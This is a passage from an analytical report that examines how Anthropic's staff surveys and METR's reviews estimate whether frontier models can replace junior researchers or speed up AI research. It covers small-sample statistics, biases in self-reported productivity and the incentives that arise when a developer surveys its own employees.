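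The Opus 4 survey could not rule out that half of similar staff would have said yes. Surveys this small are also bad at detecting early signs of change. If one in ten employees came to believe that a model could replace a junior researcher, a survey of seven people would have a 48% chance of including none of them, and a survey of 16 would have a 19% chance.

The bounds assume a random sample, which Anthropic did not have. The Opus 4.5 result, for example, mostly reflects heavy users. If all 18 respondents had come at random from the top 30 users, it would be unlikely that more than three of those 30 would say yes, but we would still know very little about the rest of the staff.

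A larger problem is that the share of staff who say yes is not the probability that the model qualifies. Suppose all 16 respondents at Anthropic had thought there was a 40% chance of turning Opus 4.6 into an L4 within three months. The question asked whether the chance was above 50%, so they would all have answered "unlikely", and the share saying yes would have been zero. METR makes the same complaint about the answer options, because the lowest option covered everything below 50%.

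Respondents can also all be wrong for the same reason, and then it doesn't help to ask more of them. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of qualifying, judged before the survey. If it does qualify, suppose there is a 30% chance that everybody misses it, perhaps because nobody has built the right tools yet. If it doesn't qualify, everyone correctly says no. After a unanimous no, the chance that it qualifies is

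(0.1 × 0.3) ÷ (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 3%.

The 3% figure is reassuring, but it would be the same with 16 respondents or 1,600. It depends heavily on the 30%, which the survey gives no information about.

The share of yes answers would be more informative if each respondent worked in a different field. Anthropic asked about an L4 in the respondent's own field, so the share could then be a very rough estimate of how many fields the model could handle. A single yes would be a reason to look closely at that person's field, even if 17 colleagues said no.

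### How much respondents could know

The first three surveys involved a little over two hours of deliberate testing, which is long enough to see a model fail at a hard task but not to learn whether it would stay on task for several weeks. Sonnet 4.5's respondents had also used early versions in the weeks before release. Anthropic opened an early version of Mythos Preview to wide internal use on February 24 and published the survey on April 7, so most staff could have used it for six weeks at most. They could have given it a few week-long tasks in that time, but would have had little chance to see how the results held up.

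Staff who have used a model only briefly could misjudge it in either direction. They may underrate it because they have not learned to use it well, or overrate it because they have not yet found the mistakes in its work.

The newer question is even harder, because respondents have to forecast what better tools would do. On the kernel task, Anthropic got a best speed-up of 190x from Opus 4.6 with its standard scaffold and 427x with an experimental one. The newer Mythos Preview later reached 399x with the standard scaffold, so on this one task a better scaffold raised the speed-up more than a newer model did.

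Respondents' answers also suggest that tools matter a great deal. Four of the seven people in the Sonnet 4.5 survey told Anthropic that most of their productivity gain came from Claude Code rather than the improved model. In the Opus 4.5 survey, most said they would rather lose the new model than Claude Code. Some Opus 4.6 respondents thought the model would already qualify with powerful enough scaffolding, so part of the disagreement was probably about how quickly anyone could build it. METR is especially sceptical that people can judge the upper limits of a model they haven't used much.

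### Why insiders are still worth asking

Before a release, employees are the only people who have used the model for real research at the company, and they know what an L4's job there involves. From its first survey onwards, Anthropic argued that a representative set of test tasks could be more expensive and less effective than measuring the model's effects inside the company. Employees can also report faults that nobody had thought to test for.

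Outside evidence tends to arrive later. METR agreed that Opus 4.6 was not close to automating research, but it relied on its own tests and on the absence of credible reports of such automation after months of public use. A company has to decide whether to release a model before it has evidence from public use. That evidence may never exist for a model like Mythos Preview, which few outsiders could use.

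It is less clear which insiders to ask. Heavy users know a model better than people who rarely use it, but Anthropic points out that heavy users' work may be unusually easy to automate. In February 2026, Anthropic moved from surveying heavy users towards surveying a broader group, and said it eventually wanted answers from a wider range of technical staff. The change was reasonable, but it makes the Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 results hard to compare.

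### Replacing an L4 and doubling the pace of progress

If a survey reliably shows that a model can't replace a junior researcher, then the model can't replace the whole research staff either, which is one of the two ways to cross Anthropic's current threshold. The threshold could still be crossed the other way, through a doubling of the pace of progress.

A model can be a poor replacement for a junior researcher and still speed up research a lot. Several respondents told Anthropic that Opus 4.6 had enough "raw power" for L4 work, and that it sometimes finished a week-long L4 task in less than a day with some help from a person. A company might not hire someone who needed that much help, but a senior researcher with several such assistants could get far more done. METR describes an extreme case in which AI does all the engineering, runs the experiments and analyses the results, while people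 only choose the overall direction. Progress could then speed up massively even though people were still essential.

AI could also replace junior researchers without doubling progress. Suppose they do 30% of a company's research work and AI takes over all of it instantly. By Amdahl's law, the staff would work 1 ÷ 0.7 = 1.43x as fast, and in Greenblatt's central model overall progress would be only about 14% faster. The 14% estimate is probably too low, because the company could run many more copies of the model than it has junior staff. How much the extra copies would add depends on their cost, how well they work together and how much computing power is left for experiments, and the replacement question doesn't cover any of these.

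Anthropic's old policy treated replacement and acceleration separately. It set a higher threshold, AI R&D-5, for dramatic acceleration and listed a separate, preliminary measure for it. In the Mythos Preview card, however, Anthropic wrote that the survey results were consistent both with the model not being a drop-in L4 and with AI not being about to compress two years of progress into one. But the replacement answers alone would also be consistent with a large speed-up. Anthropic's conclusion about acceleration depends more on a separate argument, that a speed-up of that size would probably require a model able to fill many senior research roles, or one with specialised abilities so extreme that staff would notice them. METR's example challenges the first part of that argument, since the senior people in it keep their jobs.

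## Staff surveys that ask how much more people produce

The replacement question doesn't measure how much a model speeds up the people who use it, so Anthropic has also asked its staff to estimate the speedup. Their answers rose from a 50% gain in August 2025 to about 4x in March 2026. No published trial has timed the same people on the same work, so neither figure has a direct check. Both are probably too high, but it is hard to tell by how much.

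### Anthropic's own figures

*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) surveyed 132 of the company's engineers and researchers in August 2025. They reported using Claude in 59% of their work and getting 50% more done on average, or 1.5x. They recalled using it in 28% of their work a year earlier and getting 20% more done. Sixty-eight of them answered a post on the company's internal Slack channels, and the other 64 were among 207 people Anthropic messaged directly, a response rate of 31%. Anthropic acknowledges that people with strong opinions about Claude, good or bad, may have been more likely to reply.

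The 50% average is imprecise because the questionnaire, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, offered bands of 20 percentage points, with a top band for anything above 100%. About 14% of respondents chose the top band. Counting each of them as 200% more productive instead of 110% would raise the average by about 13 points. The bands also couldn't identify a gain like 4x, because someone who got slightly more than twice as much done would tick the same box as someone who got eight times as much done.

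Anthropic knew about the gap between perceived and measured productivity in METR's first trial. It pointed out that its own employees said they kept for themselves the kinds of work AI had done badly in that trial, so their reported gains might reflect skill in choosing what to delegate. That skill could explain a real gain, but it is little reason to trust the employees' estimates, because METR's developers could also choose when to use AI and still misjudged its effect.

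In February 2026, the 16 people who answered the replacement question for Opus 4.6 also estimated their productivity gains. Anthropic reported gains from 30% to 700% (1.3x to 8x), with a mean of 152% and a median of 100% (2x). Without the highest answer, the mean would fall to about 115%. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic based its judgement about Opus 4.6's research ability mainly on this survey.

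The 4x figure comes from a larger poll in March 2026, when Anthropic asked 130 people from across its research teams to compare their output using Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without any AI models. The median answer was about 4x, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. METR describes it as a Slack poll, so people may not have spent long on their answers.

Anthropic expected the true uplift to be "somewhat lower". It thought many respondents might not have considered the biases involved or the finer points of the question, and cited METR's finding that developers can overestimate their gains. It still found the overall claim plausible, and believed a significant fraction of its technical staff were doing their core work multiple times faster than they could without AI. "Somewhat lower" could mean 3.5x or 2x, which would have quite different implications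 for a threshold.

The median answer doubled from 2x to 4x in about two months. Mythos Preview was a much stronger model, but a doubling across all of research still looks large. In METR's November pilot, switching from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5, which is newer than Mythos Preview, made people 1.8x as fast on an optimization task well suited to AI. Some of the jump may come from asking different people. Novelty may also have contributed, since staff had used Mythos Preview for five weeks at most. People with a new model may think of the jobs it has made quick before they notice which jobs now take up most of their time.

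Greenblatt put Anthropic's serial labour acceleration at 1.55x. He wrote for Redwood Research that he believed reasonably informed employees who had thought about it in some detail would also give a figure closer to 1.5x than 4x. For research engineering alone, he guessed about 1.75x. His measure also counts time in meetings, so it could be lower than 4x even if the poll was accurate about project output, but this difference in definitions is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

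Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a much lower number in a Dwarkesh Podcast interview released on February 13, 2026. He guessed that coding models gave "a 15-20% total factor speed up", compared with maybe 5% six months earlier. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, had just asked him about METR's first trial. Amodei replied that the gains inside Anthropic were unambiguous, because the company sees its productivity every few months when it launches a model. Launches show how fast Anthropic is moving, but they give little evidence of how fast it would move without AI.

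Amodei and his staff were probably estimating different things. In economics, total factor productivity is output relative to all inputs combined, including equipment as well as labour. His 15–20% would then be a gain for the whole development process, where computing power also limits the pace. Staff estimated that they worked roughly 1.5x as fast for August 2025 and 2x as fast for February 2026. In Greenblatt's central model, those gains speed up overall progress by about 17% and 31%, compared with Amodei's figures of 5% and 15–20%. The difference in definition therefore explains a lot of the disagreement, but Amodei's figures are still well below what his staff's estimates imply.

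Bottlenecks between people may explain some of the rest. If nine people on a ten-person project become 4x as fast and everybody still has to wait for the tenth, those nine can truthfully report 4x while the project hardly speeds up. A well-run company would move people to the work that was holding the project back, but that takes time.

### METR's survey of 349 technical workers

Between February and April 2026, METR ran a larger and more detailed survey, mostly of people outside the AI companies. The 349 respondents included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. On average, they had been programming for 12 years, using AI to program for 19 months, and using agents for 7 months. Half regularly used Claude Code.

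One question was about speed, and its median answer was 3x. The other three tried to get at the value gain in different ways:

- how many months it would have taken without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's
- how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, the team would need as a replacement
- what fraction of the value the respondent would have produced without AI.

Someone whose work is twice as valuable with AI should answer two months to the months question and half to the fraction question. METR expected somewhat higher answers to the copies question, because two people have to coordinate, unlike one person working at double speed. But the months and fraction questions produced noticeably different results, and answers to the copies question were not clearly higher. The medians for the three questions ranged from 1.4x to 2x.

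Survey answers about productivity gains can be imprecise. A respondent might say that last month's work would have taken two months without AI, and then that they would have produced 70% of the value without it. Both may feel like reasonable round numbers, but the first means a 2x gain and the second a 1.4x gain.

METR also asked one of the value questions about other dates. The median respondent remembered a gain of 1.3x for March 2025, reported 2x for March 2026 and expected 2.5x for March 2027. METR notes that the 2025 figure is close to what developers in its first trial believed at the time. Those beliefs turned out to be wrong, so the agreement is not evidence that the survey answers are right.

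To catch careless answers, METR gave each response points for problems such as work hours that added up to far more than 100%, or a value gain above 1x alongside a speed gain below 1x. It removed the 10 of 359 responses (3%) with too many points. About a third had no problems. Making this filter stricter or looser hardly changes most of METR's main results, though it can shift the 3x median for speed. Answers to the different value questions were moderately correlated.

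Checks like these can identify people who misread a question or clicked at random, but not an error that runs through all of someone's answers. A respondent who believes AI has doubled their output, when the real increase is a third, can answer every question consistently. METR acknowledges that it had few ways to test whether people's perceptions matched reality.

The survey did ask how much money AI was worth to people. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep their AI tools for a month, which fits with the tools being very useful. METR considers this weak evidence. It had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate salaries from each person's employer and location, and some people offered more than their estimated pay. An employee might also double their output and see none of the benefit, because it goes to the employer.

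The low response rate is a more serious problem. METR recruited people through GitHub, academic directories, the social network X and its staff's professional contacts, and only about 2% of the people it emailed took part. Suppose one in ten of the people on a mailing list gets a 3x gain from AI and the rest get 1.2x. If 11% of the first group replied and 1% of everyone else did, the overall response rate would be 2%, and the median respondent would report 3x even though the median for the whole list was 1.2x. There is no evidence that the bias was this large, but it is possible with a 2% response rate.

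Heavier and more experienced AI users reported larger gains, and so did people at startups. METR's own staff gave the lowest value estimates of any group. METR leans weakly towards the explanation that its staff knew about the perception gap and adjusted their answers towards the truth. It also suggests that they might have adjusted too far, might do different work, or might have less freedom to switch to tasks where AI adds a lot of value. If knowing about one trial can change people's answers, survey results depend partly on what respondents have read.

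METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) reports estimated time savings of about 1.5x to 13x for seven of its technical employees on tasks they did with Claude Code in January 2026. Running several agents at once may partly explain the higher figures. The analysis treats these numbers as only a soft upper bound on the true gain, so they don't contradict the modest survey answers.

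METR then examined the seven survey respondents who had claimed at least 10x on two or more of the value questions. It could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Two others made claims that didn't fit METR's sense of what agents could do. Another seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR thought this was better described as a gain in speed or quantity than in value. METR didn't have enough information to judge the remaining two.

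METR confirmed none of the seven extreme value claims. This is weaker evidence about the typical respondent, because the highest answers in any survey are the most likely to contain large errors. METR thinks averages as high as the ones it found are possible, but suspects that people would give lower answers if they thought for longer.

### How the estimates go wrong

To estimate a productivity gain, people compare how long their work takes with AI to how long they think it would have taken without it. The second time gets harder to guess the longer they use AI. One employee quoted by Anthropic had not written any code in about five months. Suppose this person correctly reports that a task took two hours with AI and guesses that it would have taken eight by hand. That implies a 4x gain, but if the task would really have taken five hours by hand, the gain is 2.5x.

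People may also count Cadillac tasks. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that greatly reduced a class of errors, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. If the engineer spent the whole month on it, the speed factor is 48x. The fixes were clearly useful, but Anthropic had not been willing to spend four years of an engineer's time on them, so the gain in value is probably much smaller.

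In Anthropic's August 2025 survey, employees estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not have been done otherwise, including dashboards, documentation, extra tests and exploratory experiments. They used Claude in 59% of their work, so this extra work made up about 16% of everything they did. If all of it had been worthless, a person who produced 1.5x as much as before would have produced only 1.5 × 0.84 = 1.26x as much useful work. The real figure is probably between 1.26x and 1.5x, because some of the extra work, such as small tools, saves time later.

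METR suspects that Anthropic's staff surveys overestimate productivity because respondents think about how long their current tasks would take without AI, when they should start from the tasks they would have done without it. The wording of the March poll doesn't fully prevent this, because a researcher can stay on the same project and run twice as many experiments, or make ten plots where two would have been enough.

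Respondents may also overestimate how much more they produce because AI makes their work easier. A task that is now mostly waiting for an agent may feel much faster even if it finishes no sooner. If the person spends the wait watching the agent, the work is more comfortable but they produce no more. Respondents to Anthropic's August survey estimated that they would not have enjoyed 44% of the work they did with Claude, so relief could easily bias their estimates. However, there is little evidence that this causes overestimates.

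People can also easily forget to count the time they spend checking the AI's work. Suppose a job takes an hour by hand, and AI produces the code in ten minutes, which looks like a 6x speedup. If reading the code takes another 20 minutes and fixing a bug the next day takes ten more, the job took 40 minutes and the true speedup is 1.5x. More than half of Anthropic's respondents in August 2025 said they could fully delegate no more than 20% of their work, so most were still doing a lot of supervision. Some said certain tasks took longer with Claude, mainly because they had to clean up its code or understand code they hadn't written.

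Other people do some of the checking. An engineer who sends out four times as many code changes may feel four times as productive, but the engineer's survey answer would not include the time colleagues spend reviewing those changes.

These errors mostly push estimates up, but people may also fail to notice small savings spread over many tasks. The freelancers in the first Copilot experiment, for instance, underestimated their gain.

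### Can the perception gap correct later answers?

METR's first trial measured how far people's estimates were from the truth. The first difficulty in correcting later surveys for the same error is deciding how to express it. Developers reported a 20% time saving, but the trial measured a 19% slowdown, a gap of 39 percentage points. The gap can also be expressed as the ratio between the reported speed factor (1.25x) and the measured one (0.84x), which is 1.49, or as the difference between them, which is 0.41. All three describe the trial equally well, but they give very different results when applied to larger reported gains.

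For example, working at 4x speed means taking 75% less time. Subtracting 39 percentage points leaves 36% less time, or a speed of about 1.6x (1 ÷ 0.64). Dividing 4 by 1.49 gives 2.7x, and subtracting 0.41 from 4 gives 3.6x. The table shows the same calculations for the other surveys, treating every answer as a speed factor.

| Survey answer | 39 points less time saved | Divided by 1.49 | Reduced by 0.41 |
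|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff, August 2025: 1.5x | 0.95x | 1.0x | 1.1x |
| Anthropic staff, Opus 4.6: 2x | 1.1x | 1.3x | 1.6x |
| METR's survey, speed question: 3x | 1.4x | 2.0x | 2.6x |
| Anthropic staff, Mythos Preview: 4x | 1.6x | 2.7x | 3.6x |

The correction in percentage points limits the time saved to 61%, a speed factor of about 2.6x, because nobody can save more than 100% of their time. It would therefore rule out a true gain of 3x, whatever people reported. Dividing by 1.49 avoids that problem, but it assumes that errors grow in proportion to the gain, and the trial gives no evidence of that.

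The error may also have changed since early 2025. Newer agents leave people with more waiting time and more code to check, which could make the error larger. But many respondents now know about the trial, and if METR's staff have already lowered their answers because of it, correcting those answers again would make them too low. The value questions need a different correction, because the trial compared estimated time with measured time.

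A single correction also assumes that everyone makes about the same error. If most people are roughly right and a few overstate their gains enormously, the mean needs a large correction and the median needs almost none. METR's seven extreme cases show that some people overstate this much, but they don't show whether the median respondent does.

METR knows of only one study that compared a survey with a field experiment on the same people using the same measure, its own first trial, so more trials like it would help. Surveys tend to give higher figures than experiments, but some of the difference may come from better tools, because apart from METR's trials, most of the relevant experiments date from 2024 or earlier and most of the surveys from 2025 or later. METR's second trial can't provide an updated correction because it lacked the most optimistic developers, whose survey answers would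 have been the most useful to check.

The correction to the March poll affects whether Anthropic is over its threshold only towards the high end of Greenblatt's range, where 3.7x labour is enough to double the pace of AI progress. There, the uncorrected 4x would put Anthropic over the threshold, while all three corrected versions would put it below.

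## Incentives and question design when a developer surveys its own staff

Adjusting the 4x figure for the perception gap corrects only for honest mistakes, but Anthropic and its employees also have a stake in what the surveys find. Anthropic avoids extra work if staff say a model can't replace a junior researcher, and its product is easier to sell if they say the model makes them several times as productive.

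### Who gains from which answer

Anthropic has described its own incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold. Under its old policy, reaching a higher threshold could have meant very costly safeguards or even a pause in development. This incentive could give a misleading picture of the risk, and GovAI reports that it was one of Anthropic's reasons for rewriting the policy in February 2026.

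Under the rewritten policy, Anthropic has lighter obligations if it admits that a model is over the threshold. According to GovAI, it commits only to pursue the relevant goals in its safety roadmap, which Anthropic says are not hard commitments. An outside party must also review the company's risk report if Anthropic has redacted it heavily. However, Anthropic seems to have written the Opus 4.6 survey for the old policy, since the survey's title refers to ASL-4, a safety level whose standards the new policy no longer mentions. Anthropic then used the result in its first risk report under the new policy.

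The evidence for pressure towards high productivity figures is more circumstantial. Anthropic sells Claude to programmers, so a large gain among its own staff could help persuade customers and investors. It could also help the case for regulation. Anthropic argues that a developer that slowed down alone would fall behind, and figures that show AI research speeding up make industry-wide rules look more urgent. None of this shows that Anthropic worded a question to get a high number.

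In 2025 a high productivity figure could also have been awkward for Anthropic, because to rule out the old threshold the company required a median estimate below 3x in its surveys on Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5. The current threshold has no such condition. The 4x figure from March 2026 would have failed the old test, but Anthropic could publish it and still conclude that the overall pace of progress had less than doubled.

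Employees may have personal reasons to answer high or low. They might hold shares in the company, know that a high answer could delay their team's next model, or want to look skilled with the new tools. Some who joined to work on safety might answer high because they would rather the company declare a threshold too early than too late. These motives are guesses, and the surveys don't measure any of them.

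Anthropic reported that few staff said Mythos Preview could replace a junior researcher, while many reported large productivity gains. We would expect this pattern if the pressures described above distorted both surveys, but also if everybody answered carefully, because an assistant can be extremely useful and still need a lot of supervision. The pattern is therefore not evidence of bias, and we have to look at how Anthropic ran the surveys.

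### The February questionnaire

In May 2026, METR published its review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. Most of Anthropic's automatic tests had saturated by then, so the company's case rested mainly on its survey of 16 staff about Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave METR the survey questions, details of its follow-up conversations with respondents, some results of its monitoring for faster progress, and an internal review of the report.

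Anthropic titled the questionnaire "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" and told staff in the opening line that it was one of the company's main pieces of evidence for deciding whether the model had reached ASL-4 for AI research. The most important question was in a table whose label referred to capabilities of an L4 "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR didn't think mentioning the purpose was inappropriate. But it found it plausible that the title and opening line made staff somewhat more likely to give answers that would rule out the threshold, and that the label nudged them towards understating what the model could do.

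METR graded each of its complaints as minor, significant or critical. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's key conclusion. A significant issue creates meaningful uncertainty about a claim but doesn't overturn the key conclusion. METR graded none of its complaints as critical.

| METR's complaint about the survey | Grade |
|---|---|
| The lowest answer on offer covered every chance below 50% | Significant |
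| Staff may be bad at judging how AI affects their work | Significant |
| Anthropic counted one missing answer as a no | Significant, in the original review only |
| The title, opening line and table label could encourage low answers | Minor |
| Anthropic followed up only with staff whose answers implied higher risk | Minor |
| Only 16 people responded | Minor |
| The risk report left out the word "modest" when describing the question | Minor, in the original review only |

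The two complaints most closely tied to incentives, about the framing and the follow-up, are minor. METR was more worried about problems that would remain even if nobody at Anthropic cared about the result. For example, a respondent with no stake in the answer would still have had no way to distinguish a 1% chance from a 49% chance.

Anthropic made an error in reporting its survey results. Its risk report stated that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five people Anthropic contacted again never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". According to METR, an accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one did not directly answer.

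The error changes the statistics only modestly. The upper 95% bound on the share of similar staff who would say yes rises from 17% to 18% without the missing person, and to 26% if that person would have said yes. But readers of the risk report could not have found the error themselves.

Leaving out "modest" also made the result look slightly stronger than it was, because someone could doubt that modest improvements to the model's tools would be enough and still think a major effort would succeed.

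METR had two further objections to the argument built on the survey. Anthropic treated AI research as an early warning for automated research in other fields, such as weapons development, without explicitly justifying this. It also concluded that the risk was low because the model couldn't fully automate research, although AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it.

METR still agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It based this mainly on outside evidence from its own tests and the model's record in public use. METR found Anthropic's private material, including examples of the model's mistakes, helpful but not sufficient. With only the evidence in the original risk report, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It said that without the outside evidence it would have asked Anthropic for much more information,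 and might have upgraded some complaints to critical if the answers had been inadequate.

### Asking only some people to reconsider

Anthropic talked to the five people who had given the higher answers and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. METR pointed out that people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed these five people hard, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

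Following up with only one side can bias a result even if the conversations are fair. Suppose 4 of 16 staff believe that a model qualifies, and a quarter of the people on each side misread the question and give the opposite answer to the one they meant. Then 3 of the 4 believers say yes, and so do 3 of the 12 doubters, which makes 6 yes answers. If the company talks only to those 6 and clears up every misunderstanding, the count falls to 3. Talking to all 16 would give the correct count of 4, because it would also find the believer who said no by mistake.

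Following up only with the people who said yes can lower the count but never raise it. The fall from five to none or one for Opus 4.6 therefore shows that some of the yes answers were unreliable, but not how reliable the 11 no answers were. Anthropic still cited that fall in April, when it suspected that the numbers for Mythos Preview would also drop after a clarifying dialogue. It didn't hold one this time, so the published figures at least use everyone's first answers.

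Anthropic used a similar approach outside the survey. In the first weeks of internal use, some people claimed that Mythos Preview had independently made a major research contribution. Anthropic checked each claim and found that the contribution was real but smaller than it had first seemed, or of a different kind. Anthropic acknowledges that checking only positive claims introduces some selection bias. These checks would miss contributions that nobody had noticed or that staff had wrongly credited to a person.

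It makes sense to check surprising answers first when time is short. A fairer check would also put the same follow-up questions to a few randomly chosen people who gave the expected answer, and report how many people gave each answer before and after the follow-up.

### Anthropic's control over the review

METR worked under a mutual non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic could review the text before publication, mainly to remove sensitive information. It made no redactions, and METR could have told readers if it had. Anthropic also had a general power to veto publication, but a veto would probably have attracted attention because Anthropic let METR say publicly throughout the process that a review was under way. METR wants future agreements to let companies redact text but not veto publication.

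METR's official review of Anthropic's risk report began on March 6, 2026. METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on March 25, a draft on April 14 and two finished versions on April 27. The original version covers the risk report as it then stood. The updated version omits two complaints because METR expected Anthropic to address them by stating that one respondent never directly answered and by adding the word "modest". METR (2026) recommends that readers use the original.

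Before METR finished its review, Anthropic published its assessment of the much stronger Mythos Preview, which the review doesn't cover. The April survey on that model repeated some of the faults METR had found. It had 18 respondents, and Anthropic again reported its forecasts around a 50% mark. Anthropic had received METR's list of disagreements less than two weeks before the results came out, so it may have had little time to change anything.

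METR assessed several companies in a pilot, and the companies had no right to approve the industry-level publication, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The report calls this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, but METR also says that it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability.

Anthropic still largely decides when outsiders can conduct a review. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's August report, that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review of that report but had not. The trust is a governance body that must approve some of these reports together with the board.

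### A field experiment with pollution auditors

Good experimental evidence on what happens when an organisation chooses and pays the people who check it comes from a very different field. In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants with high pollution potential have to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired its own auditor, who was supposed to measure its emissions and report them to the regulator. An audit often cost less than the measurements it required, which suggests that some auditors never took them.

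Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year trial with 473 plants. They randomly placed half of the plants in each region under a new system, which made four changes at once:

- Each plant had to use a randomly assigned auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee that covered the cost of measurement and a modest profit.
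- An independent agency made unannounced visits to repeat a random sample of readings. Auditors knew that there was a 20% chance of a check.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended partly on how accurate their readings were.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported that a reading was within the legal limit in 29% of audits, and many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to do this, and the plants responded by polluting less. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time also reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement came from the change in incentives rather than from better auditors. The trial can't separate the effects of the four changes, though Duflo and colleagues have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped.

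METR needs AI companies to keep giving it access, much as the old auditors needed plants to hire them again. Anthropic's survey respondents depend on the company even more, since it employs them. The trial also shows that formal penalties may not be enough to keep reports accurate, because Gujarat's auditors could already lose their certification for inaccurate ones.

The comparison is weak in other ways. METR published serious criticism of a company that could have vetoed it, and nothing in its review suggests that Anthropic's staff made up answers. A second visit can also measure the true level of pollution, whereas the only way to find out whether a model could replace an L4 after three months of work on its tools is to do the work. Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors. Their trial is good evidence that this kind of dependence can badly distort reports,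 but not of how much distortion to expect in an AI company's staff survey.

In Gujarat, the cluster of readings just below the limit was a sign that auditors were distorting their reports. A cluster of answers just below 50% in a staff survey would also be suspicious, though a preference for round numbers could also produce one. Anthropic's February question could not have revealed such a cluster, because it grouped all answers below 50% into one option.

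### Changes to the questionnaire

Neutral wording is the easiest improvement. METR recommends that Anthropic stop presenting the survey as a way to rule something out and stop asking about capabilities it doesn't expect to see. This may not help much if staff can guess what the survey is for. Anthropic could test the effect of the new wording by randomly giving half of the respondents the old wording. With 130 respondents, as in its March poll, and about 30% saying yes, the halves would have to differ by roughly 16 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. With 16 respondents, as in the February survey, they would have to differ by about 45 points, which is more than any realistic effect of wording.

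METR also suggests collecting finer probabilities, either by adding an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)" or by letting people write any percentage. Suppose 14 of 16 respondents think the chance is 2% and the other two think it is 40%. The February survey would record all 16 answers as "unlikely", just as it would if everyone thought the chance was 2%. With percentages, Anthropic would see an average of about 7% and know which two people to ask for their reasons. The numbers would still be rough, because few people can reliably tell a 1% chance from a 5% chance, especially for a model they have used for only a few weeks.

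A larger sample reduces random error but not the bias from pressure that affects everyone. Suppose 30% of staff believe that a model qualifies, but a third of them keep quiet, so only 20% say yes. A random sample of 160 people would typically give a 95% interval of about 14% to 26%, which excludes the true 30%. With 16 people, the interval would be wide enough to include it. The larger survey would therefore make the biased answer look more certain. It would still be useful for comparing groups, such as safety and product staff. METR also asks Anthropic to describe what access respondents had to the model, and for how long.

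Anonymous answers would help if employees worry about what managers or colleagues think. They would do less to counter the incentive from owning company shares, because an employee with shares benefits from a convenient answer whether or not anyone knows who gave it. Anonymity is also hard to guarantee in a group of 16, where a comment about a particular project could identify its author. It would also prevent private follow-up like Anthropic's in February. The company could avoid some of this follow-up by including a clarifying question in everyone's form, such as asking them to describe the job they have in mind.

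### Whom to ask and who should do the asking

Greenblatt's proposals, in his post for Redwood Research, mainly concern the productivity question. He wants Anthropic to publish the exact question and how long people spent answering it. He thinks the company should say so if it considers the poll a low-effort exercise, and could leave such polls out if it doesn't think they are informative. He also asks for the views of the company and key individuals, such as co-founder Jared Kaplan, based on a precise definition like serial labour acceleration.

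He cares because the answer would greatly change his forecasts. If he believed that Anthropic had a serial labour acceleration of 4x, his median estimate for when AI will fully automate coding would drop from about 4 years away to about 1.3 years. He expects that some people at Anthropic would push their forecasts later if they learned that the gain was much smaller than they thought.

Publishing the questionnaire seems worthwhile even if Anthropic changes nothing else. Most of METR's specific complaints came from reading questions that the public had not seen. Publication would also show when the company changed its wording from one model to the next.

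Greenblatt would most like to hear from employees who definitely understand the different meanings of "uplift" and are interested in AI forecasting. He says he cares much more about their views than about getting an unbiased sample. That makes sense because serial labour acceleration is easy to misunderstand, and a random employee's quick answer may be close to worthless. But the employees who have thought most about AI forecasts probably also know best what each answer would imply for the company, and they may share the same assumptions. Anthropic could survey both these employees and a random sample of staff, and report the results separately.

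He also suggests surveying managers and company leaders. A manager can see whether a whole project has sped up, which an engineer working on one part of it might miss. But managers may have their own bias. Platformer, a technology newsletter, suggests that managers feel so productive with AI partly because they benefit from doing so, while workers have more mixed feelings about using it well. At an AI company, senior people may also have the most to gain from a convenient result. Their answers would be useful to compare with their staff's, but there is no good reason to treat them as more accurate.

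Greenblatt would ideally like a third party to survey or interview people at all the AI companies in a standard way. A reader commenting on the Redwood Research post suggested a less demanding version, in which outsiders write the questionnaire and the companies run it. That would deal with leading questions and make companies easier to compare, but each company would still choose the respondents, handle the follow-up and decide whether to publish.

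METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers shows that an outside group can run a detailed survey of this kind. But most respondents worked outside the AI companies and could not have used unreleased models, so their answers can't confirm or contradict what Anthropic's staff reported about Mythos Preview. To survey company staff, an outside group would need the companies to provide contact details, permission for staff to speak freely and some information about internal models.

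The Gujarat trial suggests ways to arrange this. AI companies could pay into a common fund and have somebody else choose the surveyor, so that no company could replace one whose findings it disliked. The surveyor could then check a random 20% of respondents. In a poll of 130 people, the surveyor would interview 26 about their last week of work, asking which tasks they would have done without AI. For a few short tasks, the surveyor could also compare people's estimates with measured times. Employees would still own shares and have blind spots, but the interviews could show whether high and low answers were equally reliable.

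## How much code AI writes and what other company records show

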